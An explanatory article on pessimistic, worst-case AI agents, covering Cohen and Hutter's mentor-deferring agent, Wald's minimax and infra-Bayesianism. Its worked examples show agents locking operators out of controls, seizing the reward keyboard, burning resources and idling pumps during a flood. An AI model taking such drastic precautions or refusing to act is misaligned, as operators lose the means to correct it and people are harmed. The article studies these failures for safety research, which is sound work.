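# When pessimism makes AI agents dangerous: drastic precautions, harmful inaction and the choice of a safe default

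## What a pessimistic agent is and how it can do harm

A pessimistic agent is a decision-making system that judges each plan by its outcome in the worst world the agent still considers possible, then follows the plan whose worst outcome is best. Researchers in AI safety study such agents because their caution might stop a powerful system from doing something new and disastrous, even if nobody thought to forbid it. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule between 1939 and 1950, and economists later adopted a version of it from control engineering.

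The design can also go wrong. A pessimistic agent may seize or destroy things to forestall an imagined threat, or do nothing during a real emergency because it sees danger in every action. Sometimes the rule gives no answer, and safety depends on the system's default. Sometimes the answer depends on what the agent has learned to treat as normal, and so safety depends on its history. Neither the default nor the history has to be safe. These problems can all follow from one short calculation, which needs a few definitions.

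### Beliefs, rewards and values

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can. Because it does not know how its surroundings work, it keeps a set of world-models, which are hypotheses that predict the observation and reward that will follow each action it might take.

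Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a prior, which is a weight for each world-model before the agent has seen anything. The weights add up to 1. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The new weights are its posterior belief. Suppose an agent starts with 0.9 on "all is normal" and 0.1 on "someone is tampering". It then hears an alarm, which had probability 0.1 under the first model and 0.9 under the second. Both products are 0.09, so the agent now puts 0.5 on each model.

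Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a plan in a given world-model is the average, over the chance events in that model, of

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor in front keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a plan that earned 0.9 at every step would have a value of 0.9. To get a plan's expected value, the agent multiplies its value in each world by the belief in that world and adds up the results.

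AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a general agent, is the extreme case of this approach. It starts by giving every computable environment some probability and always picks the actions with the highest total expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* develops AIXI by extending a universal method for predicting sequences to an agent whose actions affect what comes next.

### Why designers want pessimism

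An agent that maximises expected reward has a reason to experiment. Suppose it can get 0.5 a day for 100 days by sticking to what it knows, for a total of 50. A new action has a 10% chance of yielding 1 a day from then on, a 5% chance of ending all reward forever, and an 85% chance of losing the agent one day's reward before it returns to its old routine. The expected total from trying the new action is 10 + 0 + 42.1, or about 52. By its own standard, the agent is right to accept a 5% risk of ruin for an expected gain of about two days' reward at the higher rate.

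Cohen and Hutter describe a more worrying version of the same bet. An agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard might have two world-models that fit the evidence equally well. In one, the reward is how satisfied the operators are. In the other, it is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. The agent could learn which is true by seizing the keyboard, and Cohen and Hutter argue informally, without claiming to settle the question, that a pure expected-reward maximiser would gain from the test. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) raise a similar but broader worry about AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They note that its drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose.

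Thorough exploration can also destroy or incapacitate an agent. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state back to any other, and so can undo every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent can never rule out that an untried course of action leads to something better, so it has to keep exploring. The paper proves that, provided the true environment offers no way to get near-perfect reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself. This doesn't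 apply to every expected-reward maximiser, since many would stop exploring well before that point, but it shows that exploring until you know what is best is not a safe plan where some mistakes can't be undone.

Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty." When an agent has done something many times, its surviving world-models mostly agree about the result, because the ones that disagreed have lost their weight. They can still differ widely about an untried action, and some may predict ruin. An agent that takes the lowest prediction seriously will tend to avoid that action.

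### Choosing by the worst case

The case for ignoring probabilities altogether starts from the premise that useful ones are sometimes unavailable. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Rolling a fair die involves risk, because the odds are known. Uncertainty to which a decision-maker attaches no probabilities is now called Knightian uncertainty.

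Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proposed choosing without a prior by minimising the maximum expected loss, a rule known as "minimax". The equivalent rule for rewards is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Wald thought minimax seemed reasonable when a prior does not exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. The book treats the problem as a game against Nature. Wald conceded that Nature hardly wants to hurt anyone, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

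Wald also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the minimax choice is the one that minimises expected loss under the "least favorable" prior, the beliefs for which the lowest achievable expected loss is highest. So a maximin agent can behave exactly like an agent that firmly believes something bleak, without holding that belief itself.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learning agent that handles both kinds of uncertainty. It averages over hypotheses where it has sensible weights for them and plans for the worst hypothesis where it has none. In a test environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret (the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy) was lower than that of standard learners. The problems were very simple, with no changing state to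 track, so the result is a proof of concept.

Cohen and Hutter combine the two differently. Their agent, which can also hand a decision to a mentor (a human or trusted policy), ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a worst-case set, starting from the top, until their combined weight passes a threshold β, the degree of pessimism. It then scores each plan by its minimum value across this set, so a model with weight 0.02 can rule out a plan just as easily as one with weight 0.90. Some cut-off of this kind is hard to avoid. If the agent took the minimum over every world it could conceive of, every plan would score zero, because for each action there would be some world in which that action ended all reward.

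### The pump controller

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent runs the pumps that keep a low-lying city dry. It can operate them normally (O), stand by with the pumps idle (B), or lock everyone else out of the controls and run the pumps alone (L). Its designers start with one world-model, an ordinary day, then add four more, one at a time. Each row of the table gives each plan's value in the new world, then its worst value across all the worlds so far.

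| World added | O | B | L | Worst so far (O, B, L) | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 | Operate |
| A saboteur is at work | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | Lock out |
| Operators punish lockouts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | Stand by |
| The city floods if the pumps stop | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0, 0 | Operate |
| Running the pumps bursts a main | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Three-way tie |

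Suppose the agent's beliefs in these worlds, from top to bottom, are 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Operating has an expected value of 0.857, compared with 0.478 for standing by and 0.574 for locking out. An expected-value maximiser would pick operate here, as it would have at every earlier stage.

The maximin agent changes its choice each time, and the first change is the most alarming. One possible world with a saboteur in it is enough to make the agent lock everybody out of the controls. This is a drastic precaution, meaning a large or irreversible act to forestall a possible threat. With only those two worlds in the set, an expected-value maximiser would lock people out only if it gave the saboteur a probability above 3/7 (about 43%). The maximin agent does so whatever the probability, as long as the saboteur is in the set. In Wald's terms, the least favourable prior here is certainty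 that there is a saboteur, and the agent acts as if it held that prior. A lockout seems minor to the agent because its values leave out most of the harm. On an ordinary day a lockout lowers the agent's score by 0.3, and that figure doesn't include the harm to the operators of losing the means to correct the system.

When the designers add a world in which operators punish lockouts, the agent stops seizing control and stands by. This is an improvement in one respect, but the agent has idled the pumps to raise its worst score from 0.1 to 0.2 in a world it believes in at 4%, and it gives up 0.4 in the two worlds that together hold 93% of its belief. Standing by wouldn't be the right response even to gloomier beliefs, because it beats operating only if the saboteur has more than 80% of the weight, and locking out is then better still. Wald's theorem doesn't justify standing by either. It lets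 the decision-maker randomise, and a 60:40 lottery between operating and locking out beats standing by in all three worlds, but this agent has to commit to one plan. If the flood world, which hasn't yet entered the set, turns out to be the true one, the agent's inaction will be harmful because the idle pumps will let the city flood.

Adding the flood world makes the agent choose to operate again, as it did at the start, but for a different reason. The saboteur world is still in the set, and operating still scores only 0.1 there, but it is now the best choice because the other two plans can score zero. Someone who watched only the agent's behaviour would see a sensible controller and not realise how close it was to switching again. Adding the burst main gives every plan a worst value of zero, so maximin can no longer rank them.

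A higher β does not always make the agent more careful. With the beliefs above, the agent chooses to operate at a β of 0.80, to lock out at 0.92, to stand by at 0.95 and to operate again at 0.98. At 0.995, the result is the tie.

The order of the flips depends on the chosen numbers, but abrupt switching also occurs in much simpler models. In *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), the economist Gadi Barlevy considers a policymaker, such as a central bank, that wants to cancel out a disturbance of known size using a tool whose strength it knows only to within a range. If every strength in the range is positive, the worst-case rule is to divide the disturbance by the midpoint of the range. If the range includes negative strengths, so that the tool might backfire, the rule is to do nothing. For a disturbance of 1 and a strength between 0.1 and 1.5, the policymaker should apply 1.25 units, which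 is more than the 1 unit it would apply if it knew the strength was exactly 1. If the bottom of the range is −0.1 instead of 0.1, it should apply nothing. A small change in the lowest strength the policymaker considers possible can therefore switch the rule's recommendation from overreaction to inaction. Barlevy points out that near the switching point the two policies have almost the same worst-case loss, but their losses in other scenarios can differ enormously.

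A lot therefore depends on which worlds the designer includes. Occasionally the problem determines them. In Barlevy's example, a hiker wakes up exactly a mile from a straight road but doesn't know which direction it is in. The road must touch a circle one mile in radius around the hiker, and mathematicians have found the path that guarantees reaching it in the shortest worst-case distance, about 6.4 miles. The designer of a pump controller has no such constraint to work from and has to make up the list of worlds. Each addition to the table looks like a reasonable thing to worry about, and the agent has no protection against a danger that isn't on the list.

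The designer also has to decide how to weigh the worlds. Expected value works well in the example because the 0.90 on an ordinary day is assumed to be a good estimate. As Aryal and colleagues stress, an agent whose models are all wrong can still become confident in a false conclusion. Pessimism is meant for that situation, so the expected values in the example aren't a reason to drop it. They do raise the question of how much a 4% world should influence the agent's decisions, and which ones.

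When all three plans tie at zero, the worst-case rule doesn't determine what happens to the pumps. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands over to its mentor. A carelessly written controller might take the first plan in its list, or carry on with whatever it was doing. The safe default is what the system does when the agent will not or cannot choose, and despite its name it may not be safe. In this city, stopping the pumps and waiting for a human is safe in some of the five worlds and fatal in one of them.

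A harmless-looking history can also lead to harm, because it affects what the agent counts as known behaviour. Suppose the agent locked the operators out several times during routine maintenance and its reward continued as normal. Those episodes become part of its precedent, the record of which kinds of event have already happened. They are also strong evidence against the world in which lockouts earn nothing, so that world drops out of the set. Across the remaining ordinary, saboteur and flood worlds, the worst-case values are 0.1 for operating, 0 for standing by and 0.5 for locking out, so the agent locks everyone out again even though there is no maintenance to do.

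## Building a pessimistic learner that defers to a mentor

A weak agent in a simple environment can easily avoid unforeseen disasters if it watches a mentor and takes only the actions it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. In a complex environment, an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore combines the worst-case rule with the option of asking for help. They proved results about how well it performs and what it avoids, but the safety result can require far more pessimism than the pump example has used so far.

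### How the agent decides

At each step the agent does the following.

1. It forms its worst-case set as before, from the most probable world-models down, until they cover more than β of its belief.
2. It finds the maximin plan for that set. The plan's worst value is the pessimistic value, Y.
3. It draws one world-model at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight. In the same way it draws a mentor-model, which is a hypothesis about how the mentor chooses actions. It then works out the value, X, that this mentor would achieve in this world.
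4. It draws a positive random number, Z, as noise. Z could be uniform between 0 and 2, for example.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent takes the first action of its own plan.

The random draw in step 3 is a version of Thompson sampling, a 1933 method. It stops the agent from ignoring unlikely but valuable possibilities. If the agent assigns a 2% chance to the mentor knowing a much better way of working, about 2% of its draws will include that possibility, and some of those will lead it to ask the mentor.

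The noise must be positive so that the agent stops asking once the mentor offers no advantage. It must have some chance of being tiny, so that the agent sometimes asks even when the mentor's advantage is small. It must also have some chance of exceeding 1, the highest possible value, so that the agent sometimes acts for itself however large the mentor's advantage seems. The exception is when Y is zero, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, and the agent always defers to the mentor.

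### Catching up with the mentor

Write μ for the true environment. Cohen and Hutter assume that μ is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models. They prove that, with probability 1, as time goes to infinity,

lim inf (value of the agent's own policy in μ − value of the mentor's policy in μ) ≥ 0

Any shortfall in the agent's performance relative to the mentor's tends to zero over time, and the agent may end up doing better. The probability that it asks the mentor also provably tends to zero.

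The rough argument is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed clearly more valuable than the agent's. The agent would then continue to have a real chance of asking the mentor, and would keep seeing what happens when the mentor is in charge. World-models that predicted this wrongly would lose weight until every model in the worst-case set agreed about where the mentor's policy leads. The pessimistic value of that policy would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value, its own plan would have to be worth about as much as the mentor's or more, which contradicts the assumption. Once the mentor's advantage has gone, X rarely exceeds Y by more than the noise, so the agent rarely asks.

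Both values in this comparison start from the situation the agent has already reached. If it floods the city in its first week, the result compares its later performance with what the mentor could achieve in a flooded city. No guarantee for general environments could cover the early losses, because some environments contain traps that a learner can't know about in advance. The agent also might never stop asking the mentor questions. If its probability of asking at step t were 1/t, it would approach zero while the expected number of questions grew without limit.

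The results also don't specify how long the agent takes to catch up. Later work on asking for help gives finite-time results in a different setting, where an adversary can choose the environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking on a fixed share of steps or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But for mentor policies in a class that a learner could master in the absence of danger, the paper gives an algorithm whose rate of asking and shortfall against the mentor both approach zero as the time horizon grows.

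*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a mentor and on the agent's ability to transfer knowledge between similar states. In the 2025 version, the agent acts for itself when the current state is close enough to relevant states it has asked about before, and otherwise asks the mentor. This is a more direct test of novelty than the disagreement among world-models that Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on, but someone has to supply a sensible measure of closeness.

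### Respecting precedent

The safety result is about events, meaning any conditions on the history up to and including the latest action. One example is "the latest action locks out the operators". Another is "everyone is probably about to be dead", which Michael Cohen gave in the post announcing his and Hutter's design.

Take an event E that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and Hutter's theorem concerns the probability that the agent will never, in its whole lifetime, be the one to make E happen for the first time:

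probability ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial weight on the true environment, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The guaranteed probability approaches 1 as β does. The mentor might still cause E, and after that the theorem no longer limits the probability that the agent will cause it too.

The proof uses an imaginary world, μ_E, which is identical to the true environment, μ, except that if E ever happens, the reward is zero from then on. The agent's world-models include every one that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory, and checking for E at each step doesn't break those limits unless E is too hard to detect. So if μ is among the agent's models, μ_E is too, without anyone having to add it by hand.

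Until E happens, the two worlds make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other, and the weight of μ_E divided by the weight of μ stays at its starting value, c_E. Misleading evidence could still reduce both weights, but it is unlikely to reduce them by a large factor. Cohen and Hutter show that the chance of the true world's weight ever falling to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. For k = 100, that chance is at most 1%.

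Suppose μ_E has a weight greater than 1 − β. The models outside the worst-case set have a combined weight less than 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set. Any plan whose next action triggers E is worth zero in μ_E, so its worst-case value is also zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that plan. If no plan does, the zero condition applies and the mentor decides. In both cases, the agent doesn't trigger E itself.

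In the bound, c_E w(μ) is the starting weight of μ_E, so the chance of failure is at most 1 − β divided by that weight. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 1/1024, so that μ_E starts with a weight of about 0.00001. For the bound to guarantee at most a 1% chance of failure, β has to be about 0.9999999. At a β of 0.999, the bound is about 102, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

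Those inputs are optimistic. An agent is very unlikely to start with 1% of its belief on an exactly correct model of the world. If each extra bit of program halves a model's weight, a c_E of 1/1024 allows only ten bits for describing the event, little more than one character of text. If the description took 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be below 10⁻³⁴.

As a partial remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions and then treating the agent's updated belief as its starting belief, which might make w(μ) quite large. In this example, that would help by a factor of at most 100. It wouldn't change c_E, because a history without E can't distinguish μ from μ_E.

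The theorem is attractive because the designers don't need to be able to define E. They need only an upper limit on how much computation it would take to detect. But they still have to choose β without knowing how much weight μ_E has. They also have to consider delayed effects, since the theorem covers only actions that bring about E immediately. "This action will probably lead to E eventually" is a separate event, and Cohen notes that it may not belong to the same complexity class as E.

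The theorem implies that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain to avoid any action the mentor would never take, as long as such actions are also easy enough to recognise. It can still favour some of the mentor's usual actions more than the mentor does.

### The motive to take over the reward

In the keyboard example, the agent could read its reward as the operators' satisfaction or as whatever someone types. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that rewards can't teach an agent to rule out the second kind of reading. Whenever the operators send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

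Pessimism might make the ambiguity harmless. Suppose doing the job is worth 0.8 in both world-models, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the keyboard model but only 0.05 in the satisfaction model. An agent that maximises expected value will seize the keyboard once it assigns the keyboard model a probability above about 79%, and it may have reason to experiment before then. A pessimistic agent with both models in its worst-case set compares the lowest value of each action, 0.8 for the job and 0.05 for the seizure, and does its job even if it assigns the keyboard model a probability of 97%.

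The agent avoids seizing the keyboard only if both models are in the set. If it assigned 97% probability to the keyboard model and β were 0.95, the set would contain only that model, and the agent would seize the keyboard. Cohen's intuition is that the β needed to prevent this is much lower than the β the theorem needs for an event like everyone's death.

Both the worry and this reassurance are informal arguments. Cohen and Hutter say that, in the spirit of pessimism, readers should take the worrying half of the argument more seriously and demand more rigour from the reassuring half. They add that if the argument fails, the formal results are still valid but somewhat less interesting.

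The pessimistic agent can fail if it also considers a third model, in which a rival is about to grab the keyboard, doing the job is worth only 0.01, and seizing the keyboard first is worth 0.5. The worst-case values are now 0.01 for doing the job and 0.05 for seizing the keyboard, so the agent seizes the keyboard.

A corollary of the theorem deals with this case. Cohen and Hutter call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if there is some future situation in which a plan could trigger it and still have a positive value. They prove that, with at least the probability given by the theorem's bound, an event without precedent is not useful in this sense to the pessimistic agent. If nobody has ever seized the keyboard, and μ_E is in the set, then seizing it has a worst-case value of exactly zero, so the agent prefers the job, which has a value of 0.01. But β must be high enough to get μ_E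 into the set, which may be much higher than seemed necessary from the informal argument.

### How β changes the pump controller

The same thing happens in the pump example. Suppose the agent has the same beliefs as before and knows its mentor would always operate the pumps normally, and the noise is uniform between 0 and 2. The table shows what the agent does on its first step.

| β | Last world to enter the set (belief) | Agent's own choice | Pessimistic value | Chance of deferring |
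|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Ordinary day (0.90) | Operate | 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.92 | Saboteur (0.04) | Lock out | 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.96 | Punished lockouts (0.03) | Stand by | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.98 | Flood (0.02) | Operate | 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.995 | Burst main (0.01) | None | 0 | 100% |

At a β of 0.92, the agent plans to lock the operators out, a plan with a pessimistic value of 0.5. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's policy is worth more than this in the world it samples and the noise is smaller than the difference. It has a 93% chance of sampling a world where the mentor's policy is worth 0.9, which puts the mentor ahead by 0.4, and the noise is smaller than that 20% of the time. It has a 2% chance of sampling the flood world, where the mentor is ahead by 0.3 and the noise is smaller 15% of the time. In the other two worlds the mentor looks worse than the lockout, so the agent doesn't defer.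 The total chance of deferring is 0.93 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.15, or about 19%.

So this agent has an 81% chance of locking everyone out on its first step, whereas a less pessimistic agent, with a β of 0.85, would have run the pumps normally. The agent can ask its mentor, but it rates its drastic plan too highly to ask often.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the ordinary day is the true world and E is a lockout, then μ_E is the world with punished lockouts, which matches the ordinary day except that a lockout earns nothing. Its weight is 0.03, so the theorem limits the chance of failure to (1 − β)/0.03. At β = 0.92 the limit is about 2.7, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 1% requires a β of 0.9997. When β is between 0.90 and 0.94, the agent is pessimistic enough to take the saboteur seriously but not enough to take seriously the possibility that a lockout earns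 nothing.

At 0.9997 the design works as intended. Suppose a normal day of pumping has probability 0.1 in the saboteur and burst-main worlds and probability 1 in the other three. All five worlds start in the set, so the mentor runs the pumps for the first two days. By then the burst-main world has lost enough weight to drop out, and the agent plans to operate. Its pessimistic value is 0.1, and it has a 40% chance of deferring. After the third normal day the saboteur world drops out too, which raises the pessimistic value to 0.8 and lowers the chance of deferring to 5%.

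A day of watching the mentor would also help the agent with a β of 0.92. It would then assign 94% of its belief to the ordinary day and choose to operate. But if an alarm later raised the saboteur's weight to 10%, it would go back to locking people out. The agent with a β of 0.9997 would not, because its set would still include the world where lockouts are punished.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. This assumption is reasonable if the agent considers every computable environment, but any practical system will consider far fewer. Since μ_E is a copy of the true environment with one change, an agent that has no exact model of the true environment also lacks μ_E, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

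The performance results also require every reward the agent receives to stay above some positive minimum. The agent can model a reward of zero, but the operators must never give it one. In the pump city, they would have to keep giving it a small reward even during a flood. Cohen says breaking this rule would invalidate the performance results but not the safety results. The zero condition could then keep recurring, and the agent would keep handing over to the mentor.

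Deferring is only as safe as the mentor. The agent's performance is guaranteed to match the mentor's, however poor that is, and the theorem allows the mentor to cause E. In work on a different mentor-guided agent, Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert" because their results don't require the mentor to be close to optimal. They add that the right choice of mentor depends on which failures are most worrying, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The mentor also has to be available in time, and even a mentor with a spotless record may have done things that would be dangerous to repeat in other situations.

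The agent's choices are also hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates them by examining every possible history up to a certain horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, which gives more than 10⁴¹⁴ histories even with two actions, two observations and two levels of reward. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when its collection of world-models is very simple.

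An approximation might get around this. In the 2020 post, Cohen imagined replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary that looks for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Other researchers later independently built a similar system, RAMBO, which Cohen describes in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. One neural network learns a policy that maximises reward, while another learns a model of the environment that minimises it, subject to fitting the data fairly well. The researchers tested RAMBO on learning from fixed sets of recorded data. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both safe and superhuman.

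The safety proof depends on one particular world model, which may have a tiny weight, so an approximation that usually finds the important models could still miss it. Cohen (2023) says in a doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, that pessimistic agents need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty, and develops a faster method for one family of statistical models. That method would reduce the computation some approximations need, but it doesn't show that they would keep the theorem's guarantee.

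### Whether a safe version would be useful

Cohen's post announcing the design listed reasons for "pessimism about pessimism". A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and it is less likely to outperform people. Cohen said it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be with β high enough for its designers to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that in the worst case, an agent with a β that high might always defer to its mentor and so be useless.

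Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful. They suggest that, roughly, an agent will act on a pattern in its environment if its confidence in the pattern exceeds β. So to judge whether a 99% pessimistic agent could beat a human mentor, you can ask how often people miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. Their hesitant answer is "very often", which seems right. But in the worked example the theorem required 99.99999%, and people probably miss far fewer patterns that certain. The argument that the agent would be useful therefore applies to a much less pessimistic agent than the one the theorem shows to be safe. A β of 0.99 might still be safe in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient level of pessimism and not a necessary one, but the pump example shows why this shouldn't be assumed.

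In the podcast interview, Cohen still expected that such an agent could outperform humans, but preferred that people stick to imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, applies pessimism to imitation learning. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model predicts "operate" with probability 0.9 and "stand by" with 0.1, and another predicts 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator operates with probability 0.7, stands by with 0.1 and asks for help with 0.2.

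The correct model of the person stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight and α is the threshold for staying in. With a starting weight of 0.01, limiting the chance of dropping it to 1% requires an α of 0.0001. This is a thousand times less demanding than the earlier example, because the imitator needs only the correct model of the person, not an extra world for each event it should avoid. However, the imitator is meant only to match the person, not to do better.

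In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using this imitator as a base policy, so that a reward-seeking agent is penalised for departing from the imitator's behaviour. The agent could then perform somewhat above the human level. They cite a proof that the sum over all time of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking is finite. This is more informative than showing only that the probability tends to zero, but it still allows endless questions. They had no tractable way to build the imitator. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set, but they were reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a convincing argument that the group covers every important possibility.

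## Checking whether the worst case rewards drastic precautions

In the pump example, one world with a saboteur was enough to make the agent lock everyone out. The saboteur can do damage only with access to the controls, and the agent can remove that access. Whenever the harm in a bad world depends on some resource, an agent may be able to improve its worst case by seizing or destroying that resource.

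Suppose an agent manages a city's fuel store and keeps a share s of the fuel, where 0 means it burns everything and 1 means it burns nothing. In the ordinary world the plan is worth 0.3 + 0.7s, because the city can use whatever fuel is left. In the threat world the city gets the same benefit, but an enemy also uses the fuel to do harm of size s, so the plan is worth 0.3 − 0.3s. (These numbers are invented.)

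A maximin agent that considers both worlds will burn all the fuel, because that guarantees a value of 0.3. The worst-case value is 0 if it keeps all the fuel and 0.15 if it burns half, so it has no reason to stop partway.

A full store can do 0.7 of good and 1 of harm. If the enemy could do only 0.6 of harm with it, the plan would be worth 0.3 + 0.1s in the threat world, and the agent would keep everything. So the agent destroys a resource when, in its worst world, an enemy could do more harm with it than the city could do good. A bleak enough hypothesis could make that true of electricity or computing power.

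An agent can prefer seizing a resource to destroying it. If it could move the fuel to a vault that only it can open, and the inconvenience left the plan worth 0.6 in both worlds, it would choose that over burning the fuel. The lockout in the pump example is also a seizure.

### Infra-Bayesianism and Murphy

This problem came up in a discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and act when none of your hypotheses describes the world exactly. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor developed the theory. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the fact that a real agent is part of a world more complex than itself, so it can't model that world exactly, though it can still learn some of the world's properties.

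An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be partial. "Every other bit is 0" describes half of a sequence and leaves the rest open. Many environments fit such a hypothesis, and the agent attaches no probabilities to them. It scores a policy by the worst environment that fits, then averages these scores across its hypotheses using ordinary weights:

score = ζ₀ × (worst value under hypothesis 0) + ζ₁ × (worst value under hypothesis 1) + …

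Unlike in Cohen and Hutter's worst-case set, a hypothesis's weight affects every comparison between plans.

Diffractor and Vanessa use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst environment. *A very non technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes Murphy as a malevolent deity who knows the agent's whole policy in advance and wants the agent to lose as much as possible, but who has to obey a law. The agent has to learn what the law is. Suppose the agent is guessing the bits of a sequence, and one possible law fixes every fourth bit. If the real sequence obeys that law, a good infra-Bayesian learner will eventually get at least about a quarter of its guesses right, however strange the other bits are. The post's author was sceptical about how far such guarantees would extend and knew of no strong results for general environments.

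The theory also changes how an agent should respond to new evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a game in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- In the first, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

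Before the toss, the best worst-case plan is to say "tails" every time, which has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that came up would earn 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second. If the coin then shows heads and the agent considers only the rewards still available, each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by recording the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen.

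An agent that recalculates its worst case from scratch after every alarm can abandon a sensible plan in the same way. A check for drastic precautions should therefore cover the agent's whole plan, including what it would do after an alarm.

### The entropy-bomb objection

Commenting on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, a reader called Awenonian asked what kind of law could make the agent's actions matter. If the only law is that the world must be a valid chess position, Murphy can answer any move by putting the agent in checkmate. Awenonian thought the useful laws were those that made Murphy use up resources. But then the agent would have a reason to destroy resources before Murphy could use them.

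Awenonian later made the worry more concrete by supposing that a hidden superintelligence with exactly the wrong goals might be operating nearby. It would need energy to do its worst, so wasting energy would limit the damage. This reasoning favours "entropy-bombs", devices that use up energy so that nobody else can. Awenonian also wondered whether this was just a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision.

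In the first of several replies, one of the sequence's authors said that Murphy is only a personification of taking a minimum, not a real enemy that anyone could disarm, and that using resources to guard against bad outcomes is ordinary risk aversion. This is a fair warning about the metaphor, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the fuel calculation doesn't use the metaphor and still leads the agent to burn the fuel.

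The second reply was better. If a hypothesis gives every action the same score, it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the fuel agent puts 0.9 of its belief on a world where everything is lost whatever it does, 0.06 on the ordinary world and 0.04 on the threat world. Keeping the fuel scores 0.06 and burning it scores 0.03, and the hopeless world adds nothing to either score. Under pure maximin, however, that world would make the two actions tie at zero, as the burst main did for the pumps.

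A hypothesis in which the damage depends on the available energy doesn't drop out, because burning the energy changes the score. For this case the author compared two options under two hypotheses. Acting normally is worth 1 if things are ordinary, which has weight ζ₁, and 0 if there is a threat, which has weight ζ₀. Burning the energy is worth x₁ in the ordinary case and x₀ under the threat. Acting normally wins if

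ζ₁(1 − x₁) ≥ ζ₀x₀

The left side is the loss burning would cause if things are ordinary, multiplied by the weight on that hypothesis. The right side is the loss burning would prevent if the threat is real, multiplied by the weight on the threat.

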